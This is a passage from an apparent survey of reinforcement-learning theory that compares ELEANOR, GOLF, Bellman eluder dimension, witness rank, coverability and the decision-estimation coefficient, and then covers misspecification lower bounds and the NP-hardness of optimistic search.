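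1. θ̄ₕ must lie close to the least-squares fit, on all earlier episodes, to the targets rₕ + maxₐ ⟨φₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, a), θ̄ₕ₊₁⟩. Writing Σₕ for λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier data at step h, the difference ξ must satisfy ξᵀΣₕξ ≤ α, where √α is of order √d.
2. The function with weights θ̄ₕ must stay within a fixed range.

It then plays one episode with the greedy policy of these weights and adds the episode to the data.

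ELEANOR chooses all the weights together because the usual way of being optimistic in simpler models, adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, fails here. The bonus is not linear in the features, so the value function at the next step is no longer linear, and completeness no longer guarantees anything about its Bellman update. Errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon. ELEANOR's value functions are always linear, and they need to be optimistic only at the start of the episode.

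As with BiLin-UCB, the choice is optimistic, so the loss is at most the sum of the Bellman errors along the path. The error at step h is at most about √d times √(φᵀΣₕ⁻¹φ), and by the elliptical potential lemma these square roots add up to about √(dK) over K episodes. Each step therefore contributes d√K. If values lie between −1 and 1, the regret, which is the total loss over all K episodes, is at most of order

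dH√K + H√d·𝓘·K,

up to logarithmic factors. The number 𝓘 is the inherent Bellman error, which measures how far the linear class is from being complete:

𝓘 = max over h, sup over θₕ₊₁, inf over θₕ, sup over (s, a) of |⟨φₕ(s, a), θₕ⟩ − (Tₕ fₕ₊₁)(s, a)|,

where fₕ₊₁ is the linear function with weights θₕ₊₁, and both weight vectors range over functions with values between −1 and 1. It takes the linear function whose Bellman update is hardest to approximate, finds the best linear approximation, and reports the largest error in any state. When 𝓘 is zero, the class is complete and the second term disappears. In the ten-step process with the extra feature m², scaling m² − 5m by 1/6 brings it into the allowed range, and the best quadratic approximation to its update misses by 1/24. So 𝓘 is at least 1/24, about 0.04.

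Under exact completeness, a policy chosen at random from ELEANOR's K episodes has an expected loss of about dH/√K, so about d²H²/ε² episodes are enough for a loss of ε. This becomes d²H⁴/ε² if each reward, rather than only their total, can be as high as 1. BiLin-UCB's bound of d³H⁶/ε² is larger by a factor of dH². For d = H = 10 and ε = 1, the bounds are 10⁶ and 10⁹, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each batch of BiLin-UCB has to be accurate by itself, whereas ELEANOR's regressions combine the data from all episodes. Zanette and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order dH√K on the total loss, so no algorithm can improve on ELEANOR by more than logarithmic factors under the same assumptions. Jin and colleagues' GOLF algorithm extends the approach to complete classes that are not linear.

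ELEANOR's guarantee also requires every weight vector to have length at most √d. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, object that this narrows the model considerably, because the weights of value functions can grow without bound even when the class is complete and the weights of the rewards are small. BiLin-UCB is less sensitive to the lengths of the vectors, since its number of rounds depends on them only logarithmically. ELEANOR's joint maximisation is also hard to compute. Mhammedi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that does not need the bound on the weights, but it requires deterministic transitions.

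## Which condition contains which, and is any of them necessary?

ELEANOR relies on two properties of a complete linear class: regression can estimate Bellman updates, and at most d directions can be new. GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), by Jin and colleagues, keeps the first property by assuming completeness and replaces the second with a way of counting new directions that works for any function class.

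### Bellman eluder dimension

The count uses the Bellman residuals fₕ − Tₕ fₕ₊₁ of the functions in F. Suppose the learner has tested its hypotheses under the distributions μ₁, …, μₙ over states and actions at step h. Jin and colleagues call a new distribution ν ε-independent of these if some residual g satisfies

√( sum over i of (E_{μᵢ}[g])² ) ≤ ε and |E_ν[g]| > ε.

A distribution is ε′-independent of earlier ones when some hypothesis has small average Bellman error on all the earlier distributions but a larger error on the new one. The Bellman eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of distributions, over all steps h, in which each is ε′-independent of those before it for a single ε′ ≥ ε. This length is computed separately for the distributions that greedy policies from F produce and for those that put all their probability on one state-action pair, and the dimension is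 the smaller of the two. In the V-type version, f's own policy chooses the action, as with Bellman rank.

In the two-step example, the states x and y form such a sequence at step 2 in the V-type version. The function g has an error at x, while f has no error at x but an error of 0.8 at y. The dimension is 2 because any function with small errors at both states passes every later test.

If the Bellman rank is d, the Bellman eluder dimension is at most of order d ln(1 + ζ/ε), and it can be much smaller than the rank. Jin and colleagues give a bandit with m actions and m functions, where function i predicts 2 for action i and 1 for every other action, and all true rewards are 0. The error matrix has rank m, but the Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5 for any m, because every function is wrong by at least 1 on every action and a few tests rule it out.

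### GOLF

GOLF repeats two steps in each of K episodes.

1. Among all f in F that satisfy Lₕ(fₕ; f) ≤ (minimum over g in 𝒢ₕ of Lₕ(g; f)) + β at every step h, it selects the one with the highest predicted value at the start. Here Lₕ(g; f) is the sum, over all earlier episodes, of the squared differences between g(sₕ, aₕ) and the target rₕ + maxₐ fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁, a).
2. It plays one episode with π_f and adds the transitions to its data.

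At the end it returns one of its K policies at random. The helper class 𝒢 must contain Tₕ fₕ₊₁ for every f in F, so 𝒢 can be F itself if F is complete. The tolerance β is of order ln(|F ∪ 𝒢|KH/δ).

The algorithm is optimistic even without completeness. Q*ₕ is the true mean of its own regression targets, so no g can fit them better except by chance, and Q* satisfies the constraint whatever 𝒢 contains. Completeness helps exclude wrong hypotheses. If 𝒢 contains the Bellman update of the selected f, the subtraction removes the noise, and the squared average errors of f under all the earlier policies add up to at most about β. Without completeness, a wrong function can satisfy the constraint, as k did in the class {Q*, k}.

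To bound the loss, consider the episodes in which the selected function has an average error above ε at step h on its own path, and let there be N of them. No independent sequence is longer than d, so one of these N distributions depends on at least N/d − 1 separate groups of earlier ones. The function selected in that episode must have squared errors that add up to more than ε² on each group. Since the total is at most β, N is at most d(1 + β/ε²). Large errors are therefore rare, and over K episodes the errors at one step add up to at most about √(dβK). By optimism, the total loss is of order

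H√(dβK).

When total reward per episode is at most 1, GOLF needs about dH² ln|F|/ε² episodes, while the corresponding bound for OLIVE with the Q-type test is d²H³ ln|F|/ε². For d = H = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million hypotheses, these are about 1.4 million and 140 million episodes, ignoring constants and other logarithms. For linear classes, GOLF's bound matches ELEANOR's. Jin and colleagues also show that OLIVE works without completeness when the Bellman eluder dimension is low, but only if the sequences that define the dimension consist of distributions that greedy policies produce.

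### Witness rank

Some problems have simple dynamics but complicated value functions. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that chooses from a class of models, one of which is correct. To test a model g, the learner follows π_f up to step h, takes g's preferred action there, and compares the next state with g's prediction using a set of test functions v(s, a, s′). The misfit of g is the largest gap, over all v in the set, between the average of v that g predicts and its true average.

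In the form that Du and colleagues use, with a known reward function, the witness rank is at most d if there are d-dimensional vectors with

κ · (average Bellman error of g) ≤ ⟨Wₕ(g), Xₕ(f)⟩ ≤ misfit of g

for some κ between 0 and 1. If the test functions include the models' value functions, the misfit is at least as large as the Bellman error. The Bellman error itself can then stand in the middle, with κ = 1, so the witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank.

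Witness rank can be exponentially smaller than Bellman rank. Sun and colleagues prove this with factored processes, where each component of the next state depends on only a few components of the current one. In a simple example, the learner makes n left-or-right choices, and component i of the state records choice i. After the last choice, the process compares each record with a secret sequence and replaces the record with a mark, right or wrong. The learner receives a reward of 1 if all the marks are right and 0 otherwise. The class contains one model for each possible secret sequence.

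A learner that looks at the marks knows the secret sequence after one episode, but one that uses only value functions learns very little. Each model's value function assigns 1 to the path it considers correct and 0 to the others, and all models agree on the value of a marked state. A wrong model therefore has zero Bellman error on the path of any other wrong model. The Q-type Bellman rank and the Bellman eluder dimension are both at least 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,048,575 for twenty choices. The witness rank is 1, because with test functions that assign 1 or −1 to each component and sum the results, a model's misfit is twice the number of positions where its sequence is wrong, whatever path the learner took.

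Sun and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. They call an algorithm model-free if it can access a state only through the values that a given function class assigns to it. They construct a family of at most 2^H factored processes, all with the same reward function, that a model-based algorithm can learn in polynomially many episodes. For any model-free algorithm that uses the models' optimal value functions and far fewer than 2^H episodes, there is a process in the family on which, with probability at least 1/3, it returns a policy whose value is more than 1/2 below optimal.

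The bound depends on the function class. A richer class can reveal the state, and in the process above, adding functions that each depend on one mark would be enough. Model-based learning also needs a stronger assumption, because a class that contains the correct model always yields a class that contains Q*, but the reverse is not true. If Q* is simple but the dynamics are very complicated, the witness rank may be small while no manageable class contains the true model.

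### Neither framework contains the other

Du and colleagues show that problems with a low witness rank are generalised bilinear classes, so the marking process is a generalised bilinear class. A small bilinear dimension therefore does not imply a small Bellman eluder dimension.

The reverse implication also fails. Jin and colleagues apply the eluder dimension only to the Bellman error, but this dimension is more general than an inner product. It is small for linear functions with a small critical information gain, and it can stay small when there is no linear structure. Du and colleagues require an inner product but apply it to many other quantities. For functions of the form σ(⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩) with d features, where σ is a known increasing function, the Bellman eluder dimension is about d, while the generalised bilinear form has to use products of features and has a dimension of order d².

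In practice, the gap is smaller in this direction than in the other. Du and colleagues point out that few function classes are known to have a small eluder dimension beyond linear functions and increasing transformations of them, and their framework covers both.

Steier's survey of such guarantees instead places bilinear classes inside the problems with finite Bellman eluder dimension, and adds that a finite witness rank also implies a finite Bellman eluder dimension. Taken literally, this is true but uninformative for any process with finitely many states, because all these dimensions are then finite. If it means that a small rank implies a small Bellman eluder dimension, the marking process is a counterexample, and both original papers are correct that neither framework contains the other. The claim about bilinear classes does hold under the survey's narrower definition, which requires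 the Bellman residuals themselves to factorise and is therefore essentially Bellman rank. Steier also calls Bellman rank and witness rank incomparable, which contradicts the inequality that Sun and colleagues prove.

The table below combines the comparisons by Jin and colleagues and by Du and colleagues. A linear process has a known φ, transition probabilities ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ and rewards that are linear in φ. In a low-rank process, the learner has only a set of candidates for φ. "No" means that the condition gives no polynomial guarantee for the model in general.

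| Model | Bellman rank | Bellman eluder dimension | Witness rank | Bilinear class | Is the class complete? | Must actions be finite? | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | both types | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Linear | both types | yes | yes, with a factor A | yes | yes | no | known |
| Low-rank | V-type | V-type | yes | yes | not in general | yes | unknown |
| Linear mixture | no | no | no | yes | not in general | no | known |
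| Factored | no | no | yes | generalised | not in general | yes | known dependencies |
| Linear Q*/V* | Q-type | Q-type | no | yes | not in general | no | known in every state |
| Low occupancy complexity | both types | yes | no | yes | not in general | no | may be unknown |
| Linear Bellman complete | Q-type | Q-type | no | yes | yes | no | known |

GOLF's faster rate applies directly only where the class is complete. In the other rows with a low Bellman eluder dimension, the learner must either supply a helper class that contains all the Bellman updates or use OLIVE or BiLin-UCB, which do not need one.

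### Learnable problems that the conditions miss

Du and colleagues list two learnable problems that are outside both frameworks. In the first, Q* is linear and the transitions and rewards are deterministic. In the second, the learner is given groups of state-action pairs that share the same Q* value. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou showed that a learner can exploit such groups.

The learner avoids amplifying errors in a different way in each problem. In the deterministic case, the observed rewards give exact equations for Q*. With grouped pairs, each estimate is an average over the group's visits, and averaging cannot enlarge an error as it passes from step h + 1 to step h. Conditions on the average Bellman error use neither property.

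### Coverability

Another condition comes from offline learning, where guarantees depend on the concentrability coefficient of the dataset. Xie, Foster and colleagues asked in 2022, in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, what follows if a distribution with good coverage merely exists. They define coverability as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve:

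C_cov = minimum over μ of the maximum over π, h, s and a of dₕ^π(s, a)/μₕ(s, a).

Equivalently, C_cov can be computed by finding the highest probability with which any policy reaches each state-action pair at a given step, adding these probabilities over all pairs, and taking the largest sum across steps. A distribution μ proportional to these highest probabilities at each step achieves this value, and no distribution gives a smaller one because its probabilities must add up to 1.

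In the process with two rooms and 1,000 pictures of each, a policy reaches room X with probability at most 0.8 and room Y with probability at most 0.7. With two actions for each picture, the sum at step 2 is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.7 = 3. The occupancies of policies that react to individual pictures span 2,002 dimensions, but coverability is 3 for any class F and any number of pictures.

Xie and colleagues prove that GOLF, unchanged and without knowing the distribution μ, has a total loss of order H√(C_cov·K ln|F|) for a complete class, up to logarithmic factors. They call a visit to a state-action pair early if the expected number of visits to that pair by previous policies is below C_cov·μₕ(s, a). Each new policy adds at most C_cov·μₕ(s, a) to this number, so the expected number of early visits is at most 2C_cov·μₕ(s, a) for one pair and at most 2C_cov for all pairs at one step. Once a pair's early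 visits are over, the earlier data constrain the function's error on that pair.

Xie and colleagues also show that weaker forms of coverage that are enough for some offline methods are not enough for online learning. But coverability is not necessary. In the ten-step process where the reward depends on the fraction of left turns, every path ends in its own state-action pair, so C_cov is 1,024, but the complete linear class with two features is still easy to learn. In the marking process, both coverability and the Bellman eluder dimension are exponential, but one episode is enough to learn.

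### The decision-estimation coefficient

All the conditions so far are sufficient, and each of them fails on some learnable problem. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin published in 2021, instead defines a quantity that appears in both an upper and a lower bound. For a class 𝓜 of models and a reference model M̄, which represents the learner's current estimate, the decision-estimation coefficient is

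dec_γ = minimum over p of the maximum over M in 𝓜 of E_{π∼p}[ V*_M − V_M^π − γ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

Here p is a distribution over policies, and V*_M − V_M^π is the loss of π if M is the true model. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of π's episodes under M and under M̄. The coefficient is small if the learner can choose p so that, whichever model M is true, its policies either lose little or produce data that distinguish M from M̄. γ sets how much loss a given amount of information offsets.

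For a finite class, the algorithm E2D (Estimation-to-Decisions) has a total loss over T episodes of order

T·dec_γ + γ ln|𝓜|

for the best choice of γ, where the coefficient is the worst over reference models. In the other direction, for every algorithm there is a model in the class on which the loss is at least about min(T·dec_γ, γ), for any sufficiently large γ. The coefficient in the lower bound includes only models whose optimal value is not much higher than that of M̄.

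The tree with one better leaf illustrates the bounds. Suppose each of its K leaves has mean reward 1/2 under M̄, and one leaf has mean reward 1/2 + Δ under M. The best p chooses leaves uniformly at random. It loses about Δ and reaches the better leaf with probability 1/K. The squared distance at that leaf is about Δ², so the expected squared distance is about Δ²/K. The coefficient is therefore the maximum of Δ − γΔ²/K over Δ, which is K/(4γ). Up to constants, the upper bound becomes √(KT ln K) and the lower bound √(KT), so an average loss of ε requires between K/ε² and K ln K/ε² episodes. These two figures differ by a factor of ln K, which is about 55 for 2⁸⁰ leaves.

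In the marking process, one episode under any policy distinguishes every pair of models, so the coefficient is zero for γ ≥ 1. The total loss is then of order ln|𝓜|, which is about 14 for twenty choices. The coefficient gives the right answer here, even though the value-based conditions fail completely.

The two bounds differ by the factor ln|𝓜|, which is necessary for some problems but not others. For a bandit with K unrelated arms, the coefficient is about K/γ and the best possible loss is √(KT), which matches the lower bound. For a linear bandit with d features, the coefficient is about d/γ and the best possible loss is d√T, which matches the upper bound with ln|𝓜| of about d. The coefficient has the same form in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the factor is necessary.

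The gap is larger in reinforcement learning with value functions, because a class of models can be much larger than a class that only needs to contain Q*. Even in a tabular process with 100 states and four actions, a model has about 40,000 transition probabilities at each step, while a value function has 400 entries. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* adds optimism to the coefficient to replace ln|𝓜| with the logarithm of the number of value functions.

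*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, from October 2025, removes the optimism again and lets the learner explore only to gain information. Its coefficient is never larger than the optimistic one. For complete classes, it reduces the loss over T episodes from order T^{2/3} to order √T, the same dependence on T as GOLF's. Dropping optimism also extends the method to processes with fixed transitions and rewards that an adversary changes between episodes.

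## What happens when the assumptions hold only approximately?

Most of the guarantees so far require their assumptions to hold exactly. In a large problem, a designer can at best hope that some member of F comes close to Q*. Even if that member is within ε of Q* everywhere, the learner's loss can be far larger than ε.

### Why regression does not amplify the error

The supervised bound L(f̂) ≤ L(g) + 2ε_gen(m) holds for every g in F, whether or not F contains the truth. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives the rate for linear regression with d features. If some linear function is within ε of the truth on every input, the average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε². The first term goes to zero as n grows, and the second does not depend on d. This holds because the test inputs come from the same distribution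 as the training inputs.

A greedy policy changes the distribution of states and actions, so with a concentrability coefficient of 20, an average squared error of ε² in the data can become 20ε² on the path of the new policy. If F contains the truth, the error shrinks to zero as the data grow, and the factor of 20 only slows learning. Under misspecification, where F does not contain the truth, some error remains however much data the learner has, and the factor of 20 can still multiply it. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the interaction between misspecification and distribution shift is poorly understood even for regression.

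### How a small error can hide the best action

Suppose there are k actions, and each action b has a d-dimensional unit feature vector v_b. The inner product of any two of these vectors lies between −ε and ε. One action a*, unknown to the learner, has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The linear function with weights v_{a*} predicts 1 for a* and at most ε in absolute value for the others, so it is within ε of the true reward everywhere. If the rewards were exactly linear, action b would have reward ⟨v_b, v_{a*}⟩, and d well-chosen measurements would determine v_{a*}. An error of ε is just enough to replace these small, informative rewards with zeros. The learner then has to try (k + 1)/2 actions on average to find a*, and k can be exponential in d.

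*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a lower bound for long horizons. It again uses the deterministic two-action tree in which one state at the last level gives reward 1 and the rest give 0. Each state has its own feature vector, and these vectors are nearly orthogonal. At each level only one state has optimal value 1 and the others have 0, so using that state's vector as the weights represents the optimal values to within δ. (Here δ is the approximation error, not the failure probability.) About H/δ² dimensions are enough for all 2^H vectors.

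Any learner that returns a policy within 1/2 of optimal with probability 0.9 then needs on the order of

min( S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) )

episodes, where S is the number of states. The exponential term reaches 2^H when δ is of order √(H/d). With H = 80 and d = 10,000, an error of 0.30 is enough, and with a million features an error of 0.03 is enough. If the error were zero, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm would act suboptimally at most d times in the same deterministic tree.

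The features in the theorem represent the values of every policy, not just Q*, to within δ. The result also holds if the learner knows all the transitions and only the rewards are unknown. Almost any set of random unit vectors works, so Du and colleagues argue that the hard case is not pathological.

How the error is measured also matters. The same lower bound applies if each transition probability is within δ of a linear function of the features, since these small errors can add up to a large total over exponentially many next states. If the total error over all next states is small, polynomial guarantees exist.

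Learning can also require many simulator queries when a policy class contains a policy whose value is close to optimal. In a lower bound by Li, the best policy in the class earns as much as the optimal policy, which the class does not contain. The number of queries needed still grows with the number of state-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach, and this number can be exponential in the horizon.

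### A factor of √d restores polynomial learning

Lattimore and colleagues asked how much loss the learner must accept to avoid needing exponentially many samples. They study the one-step problem with k actions, where rewards are within ε of linear and have no noise. Their learner measures the rewards of a small set of actions and fits a linear function by weighted least squares. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, it can choose the set and the weights ρ(a) so that the matrix G = Σ ρ(a) v_a v_aᵀ satisfies v_bᵀG⁻¹v_b ≤ 2d for every action b. About 4d ln ln d + 16 actions are enough.

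Let Δ_a be the deviation of action a's reward from the linear function, which is at most ε in size. These deviations shift the prediction for action b by

| Σ ρ(a) Δ_a v_bᵀG⁻¹v_a | ≤ ε √( v_bᵀG⁻¹v_b ) ≤ ε√(2d).

Every prediction is therefore within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward, and the greedy action loses at most twice that. In the other direction, Lattimore and colleagues prove that, for some feature vectors, a learner that tolerates a loss of only τ > ε needs at least ½ exp( (d − 1)ε²/(8τ²) ) queries on average. For d = 10,000 the two bounds give:

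| Allowed loss | Value if ε = 0.001 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5ε | 0.005 | at least 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10ε | 0.01 | at least 130,000 |
| 20ε | 0.02 | at least 11 |
| 285ε | 0.285 | 88,829 are enough |

Neither bound determines how many queries the learner needs between about 10ε and 285ε. Both endpoints grow like √d, up to logarithmic factors.

To extend the method to discounted reinforcement learning, Lattimore and colleagues assume that the features represent the value function of every policy to within ε and that the learner has a simulator. The learner simulates its current policy from a small set of state-action pairs, fits the values, switches to the greedy policy and repeats. The final loss is of order

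ε√d/(1 − γ)²,

and the number of samples is about d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors that build up over the rounds, and the other from Singh and Yee's bound for the final greedy policy. Lattimore and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that the square is unavoidable. With γ = 0.9 and d = 10,000, the loss is about 10,000ε, ignoring constants. The largest possible return is 10, so the features must be accurate to better than 0.001 for the guarantee to mean anything.

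### Errors that vanish near the best action

The lower bound allows an error of ε at every action, including near-optimal ones. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) instead limits the error at each action to a fraction ρ of the gap between that action's reward and the best reward. If ρ is at most of order 1/√d, the total loss over T rounds grows like √T, with no term proportional to T. The example with the secret action is consistent with this threshold. If a* has reward τ and the linear function errs by up to ε on the other actions, then ρ = ε/τ and the lower bound becomes ½ exp((d − 1)ρ²/8), which is less than 1 when ρ = 1/√d.

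The learner may also need to know how large the error is. Lattimore and colleagues' bandit algorithm does not, because it accepts a loss of order ε√d per round. But *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows that when a learner must find exactly the set of near-best actions, linear features give no advantage without a known bound on the error. When the available actions change between rounds, the standard optimistic bandit algorithm can fail unless it widens its confidence intervals by an amount that depends on ε. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies learners that are penalised for departing from a reference policy, and its main guarantees still require the error level as an input.

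### OLIVE with approximate assumptions

Jiang and colleagues relax both assumptions behind OLIVE. A function is θ-valid if its average Bellman error is at most θ in absolute value at every step under every roll-in policy. The factorisation is η-approximate if ⟨Xₕ(f′), Wₕ(f)⟩ is within η of the average Bellman error for every pair (f, f′). Their algorithm, OLIVER, raises OLIVE's elimination threshold from φ to φ + θ, so that θ-valid functions survive, and raises the stopping threshold to match.

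OLIVER needs the same number of episodes as OLIVE, up to logarithms, and returns a policy whose loss is at most

ε + 8H√d (θ + η),

where ε is again the loss that more data can reduce. The loss is relative to the best greedy policy of any θ-valid function. If some f is within α of Q* everywhere, then f is 2α-valid and its greedy policy loses at most 2Hα. With an exact factorisation, the extra loss relative to V* is therefore at most (16√d + 2)Hα. For d = H = 10 and α = 0.0005, this is about 0.26, when the total reward is at most 1.

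The factor √d comes from the volume argument, and the tree example shows that no better analysis could remove it. If F has one function per leaf, equal to 1 on the path to that leaf and 0 elsewhere, the Bellman error matrix at the last step is an identity matrix plus a matrix of rank 1, so its exact rank is exponential in H. But Du and colleagues use the fact that a matrix of rank about H/η² can approximate the identity to within η in every entry. If the extra loss were only 8Hη, without the factor √d, setting η = 1/(32H) would give a rank of order H³ and an extra loss of 1/4. A polynomial number of episodes would then be enough to find the good leaf, which is impossible.

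The proof for BiLin-UCB also covers this kind of error. If the radius R allows for an average discrepancy of θ in every batch, the bound grows by about 3H√T·θ. Since T is about dH, this increase is about √H times OLIVER's extra loss.

### Inherent Bellman error online

When a class is only nearly complete, ELEANOR's regret includes the term H√d·𝓘·K, where 𝓘 is the inherent Bellman error. This adds a loss of about H√d·𝓘 per episode. In the ten-step process with the added feature m², d = 3 and 𝓘 is at least 1/24, so the added loss is at least 0.72, ignoring constants, when the best possible reward is 1.

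Zanette and colleagues explain why the error doesn't multiply from step to step as it did in the backward least-squares method. Each fitted function is linear, so its Bellman update is within 𝓘 of a linear function at every step. After k episodes, this error can shift the fitted value at a state-action pair by up to √k·𝓘·√(φᵀΣₕ⁻¹φ). By the elliptical potential lemma, √(φᵀΣₕ⁻¹φ) averages about √(d/k) along the learner's path, so the bound on the shift averages about √d·𝓘. ELEANOR must know 𝓘 to widen its constraint by √k·𝓘.

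Zanette and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on H√d·𝓘 in general. Their proof chains misspecified linear bandits, built as in the work of Du and colleagues. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) and *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) also have a penalty linear in 𝓘. The 2026 paper's result is for processes whose uncertain part evolves independently of the actions.

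### Inherent Bellman error offline

If a fixed dataset covers the whole state space, approximate value iteration also loses an amount proportional to 𝓘. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the weaker assumption that the data cover only the policy with which the learner must compete. With n transitions, their algorithm's loss relative to that policy is at most

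𝒞 · poly(d, H) · ( √𝓘 + 1/√n ),

where 𝒞 measures how well the data cover the policy's average features. If 𝓘 = 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger. They prove that the square root is unavoidable, even with d = H = 2 and four actions.

The difficulty comes from the greedy policy. Suppose the data determine the weight of the second feature at the last step, which is 1, but not the weight of the first, which may be 1 or −1. In one state, the two actions have features (1, 1 − 𝓘/2) and (−1, 1 + 𝓘/2). Choosing between them at random gives average features (0, 1) and an expected reward of 1. A policy that is greedy for the known weight takes the second action to gain 𝓘/2, but earns only 𝓘/2 in total if the unknown weight is 1. In a nearly identical state, the signs of 𝓘/2 are swapped, so the greedy action is the first.

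Choosing at random solves this small case. Golowich and Moitra therefore add states in which the known difference between the actions grows in small steps up to about √𝓘, where a random choice loses about that much known reward. The learner can barely distinguish neighbouring states, so it cannot switch abruptly from random to greedy choices, and it loses about √𝓘 somewhere.

Golowich and Moitra's algorithm adds random noise of size σ to the weights before it takes the greedy action. Ignoring factors of d and H, the noise adds about σ to the loss, and the Bellman updates of the noisy policy are linear up to an error of about 𝓘/σ. The sum of these two terms is smallest at σ = √𝓘, where it is about √𝓘. In the lower bound, the learner must match a policy that is not optimal, and Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be linear in 𝓘 when the data cover the optimal policy.

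According to Steier, current offline theory treats the two kinds of error separately, assuming exact realizability in one set of results and good coverage in the other. Golowich and Moitra's theorem handles both at once, but only for linear classes. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) shows that incompleteness can be harmless for some larger classes. Its bound includes only the Bellman updates of functions whose own Bellman error is small, so failures of completeness elsewhere in F need not add to the loss.

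### The smallest possible factor

Each of these penalties is an approximation factor, the ratio between the error of the learner's answer and the error of the best function in the class. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) derives the smallest factor that any learner can reach with unlimited data when estimating the values of one fixed policy with linear features. This task is easier than finding a good policy.

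If the data cover every state and the learner can tell states apart, the approximation factor is 1, as in regression, because unlimited data reveal the whole process. If the learner sees only the features, the factor is about 1/(2(1 − γ)) when error is measured by its largest value over states, or 50 for γ = 0.99. If the data miss some states, the factor depends on the process and can be infinite. Suppose all the data come from a state with feature 1, which gives reward r and leads to an unsampled state with feature 2. A linear value function with weight w must satisfy w = r + 2γw, so w = r/(1 − 2γ). With γ = 0.49, an error of e in the linear prediction for the second state shifts w by 24.5e. With γ = 0.5, the equation no longer determines w.

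Error amplification can also occur in problems without actions. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies models that generate a sequence one element at a time. For a sequence of length H, standard likelihood fitting can amplify the error by a factor proportional to H. A polynomial-time algorithm reduces the factor to the order of min(d, √H), and a matching lower bound shows that no polynomial-time learner restricted to the same class can do better than √H for all d.

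### Which assumptions degrade most gracefully

| What holds approximately | Access | Extra loss | What is proved about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear completeness | episodes | H√d·𝓘 | optimal up to logarithms |
| Validity and Bellman rank | episodes | 8H√d(θ + η) | √d is necessary |
| Linear values for all policies | simulator | ε√d/(1 − γ)² | √d is necessary |
| Linear completeness | data covering one policy | order √𝓘 | √𝓘 is necessary |
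| Linear Q* only | episodes or simulator | no general guarantee | exponential cost even at zero error |

Guarantees degrade by about the same amount under near-completeness with online data as under approximate Bellman rank. A linear class with inherent Bellman error 𝓘 contains an 𝓘-valid function and has an 𝓘-approximate factorisation for the Q-type test. The argument for OLIVER then gives an extra loss of 16H√d·𝓘, the same order as ELEANOR's. OLIVER's condition is weaker, because θ and η limit averages over the states that policies visit, while 𝓘 is the largest error in any state.

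The gap between online and offline learning under near-completeness has been proved for a learner that must match a covered policy. The ranking of linear Q* at the bottom has also been proved. It is not settled how the third row ranks against the first two, because its result uses a simulator, discounting and a different measure of error, and its horizon factor has no matching lower bound.

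## Can the guaranteed policies be computed?

The theorems for OLIVE, BiLin-UCB, ELEANOR and GOLF bound the number of episodes but not the computation that each optimistic choice takes. A computer can check a million hypotheses, but not every setting of a network with a million parameters, so a practical algorithm would have to find the best hypothesis without enumerating F.

### Why the optimistic search is hard

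Least squares and linear programming can quickly find the best of the infinitely many weight vectors in a linear class, but they need the allowed weights to form a convex set, meaning that every point between two allowed points is also allowed. The maximum over next actions in the Bellman error breaks this condition. Suppose the next state has two actions with the one-dimensional features 1 and −1. Its greedy value under the weight θ is |θ|, so a constraint that fixes this value at 1 allows θ = 1 and θ = −1 but nothing in between. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, point out that all four algorithms have to solve nonconvex problems, even when F is linear.

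Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, proved that OLIVE's search is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would therefore give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In their formulation, the learner chooses a value function g and a policy π separately. It maximises g's prediction at the start, subject to a constraint for each earlier batch of data:

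| E[ A · 1{a = π(s)} · (g(s) − r − g(s′)) ] | ≤ φ,

where 1{a = π(s)} is 1 if the random action agrees with π and 0 otherwise. Each constraint multiplies a choice of π by an error of g, so the learner cannot optimise the two separately. The search is NP-hard even in tabular processes, with exact expectations and φ = 0.

Dann and colleagues also asked whether oracles, subroutines that solve standard problems, would make OLIVE practical. They considered least squares, linear programming over value functions, and choosing the policy with the lowest average loss on a set of examples. These problems can be hard for large classes, but good heuristics exist. In a tabular process, all three oracles run in polynomial time, so if OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls to them, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*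 (2024) notes that the same argument applies to any oracle that is efficient in tabular processes.

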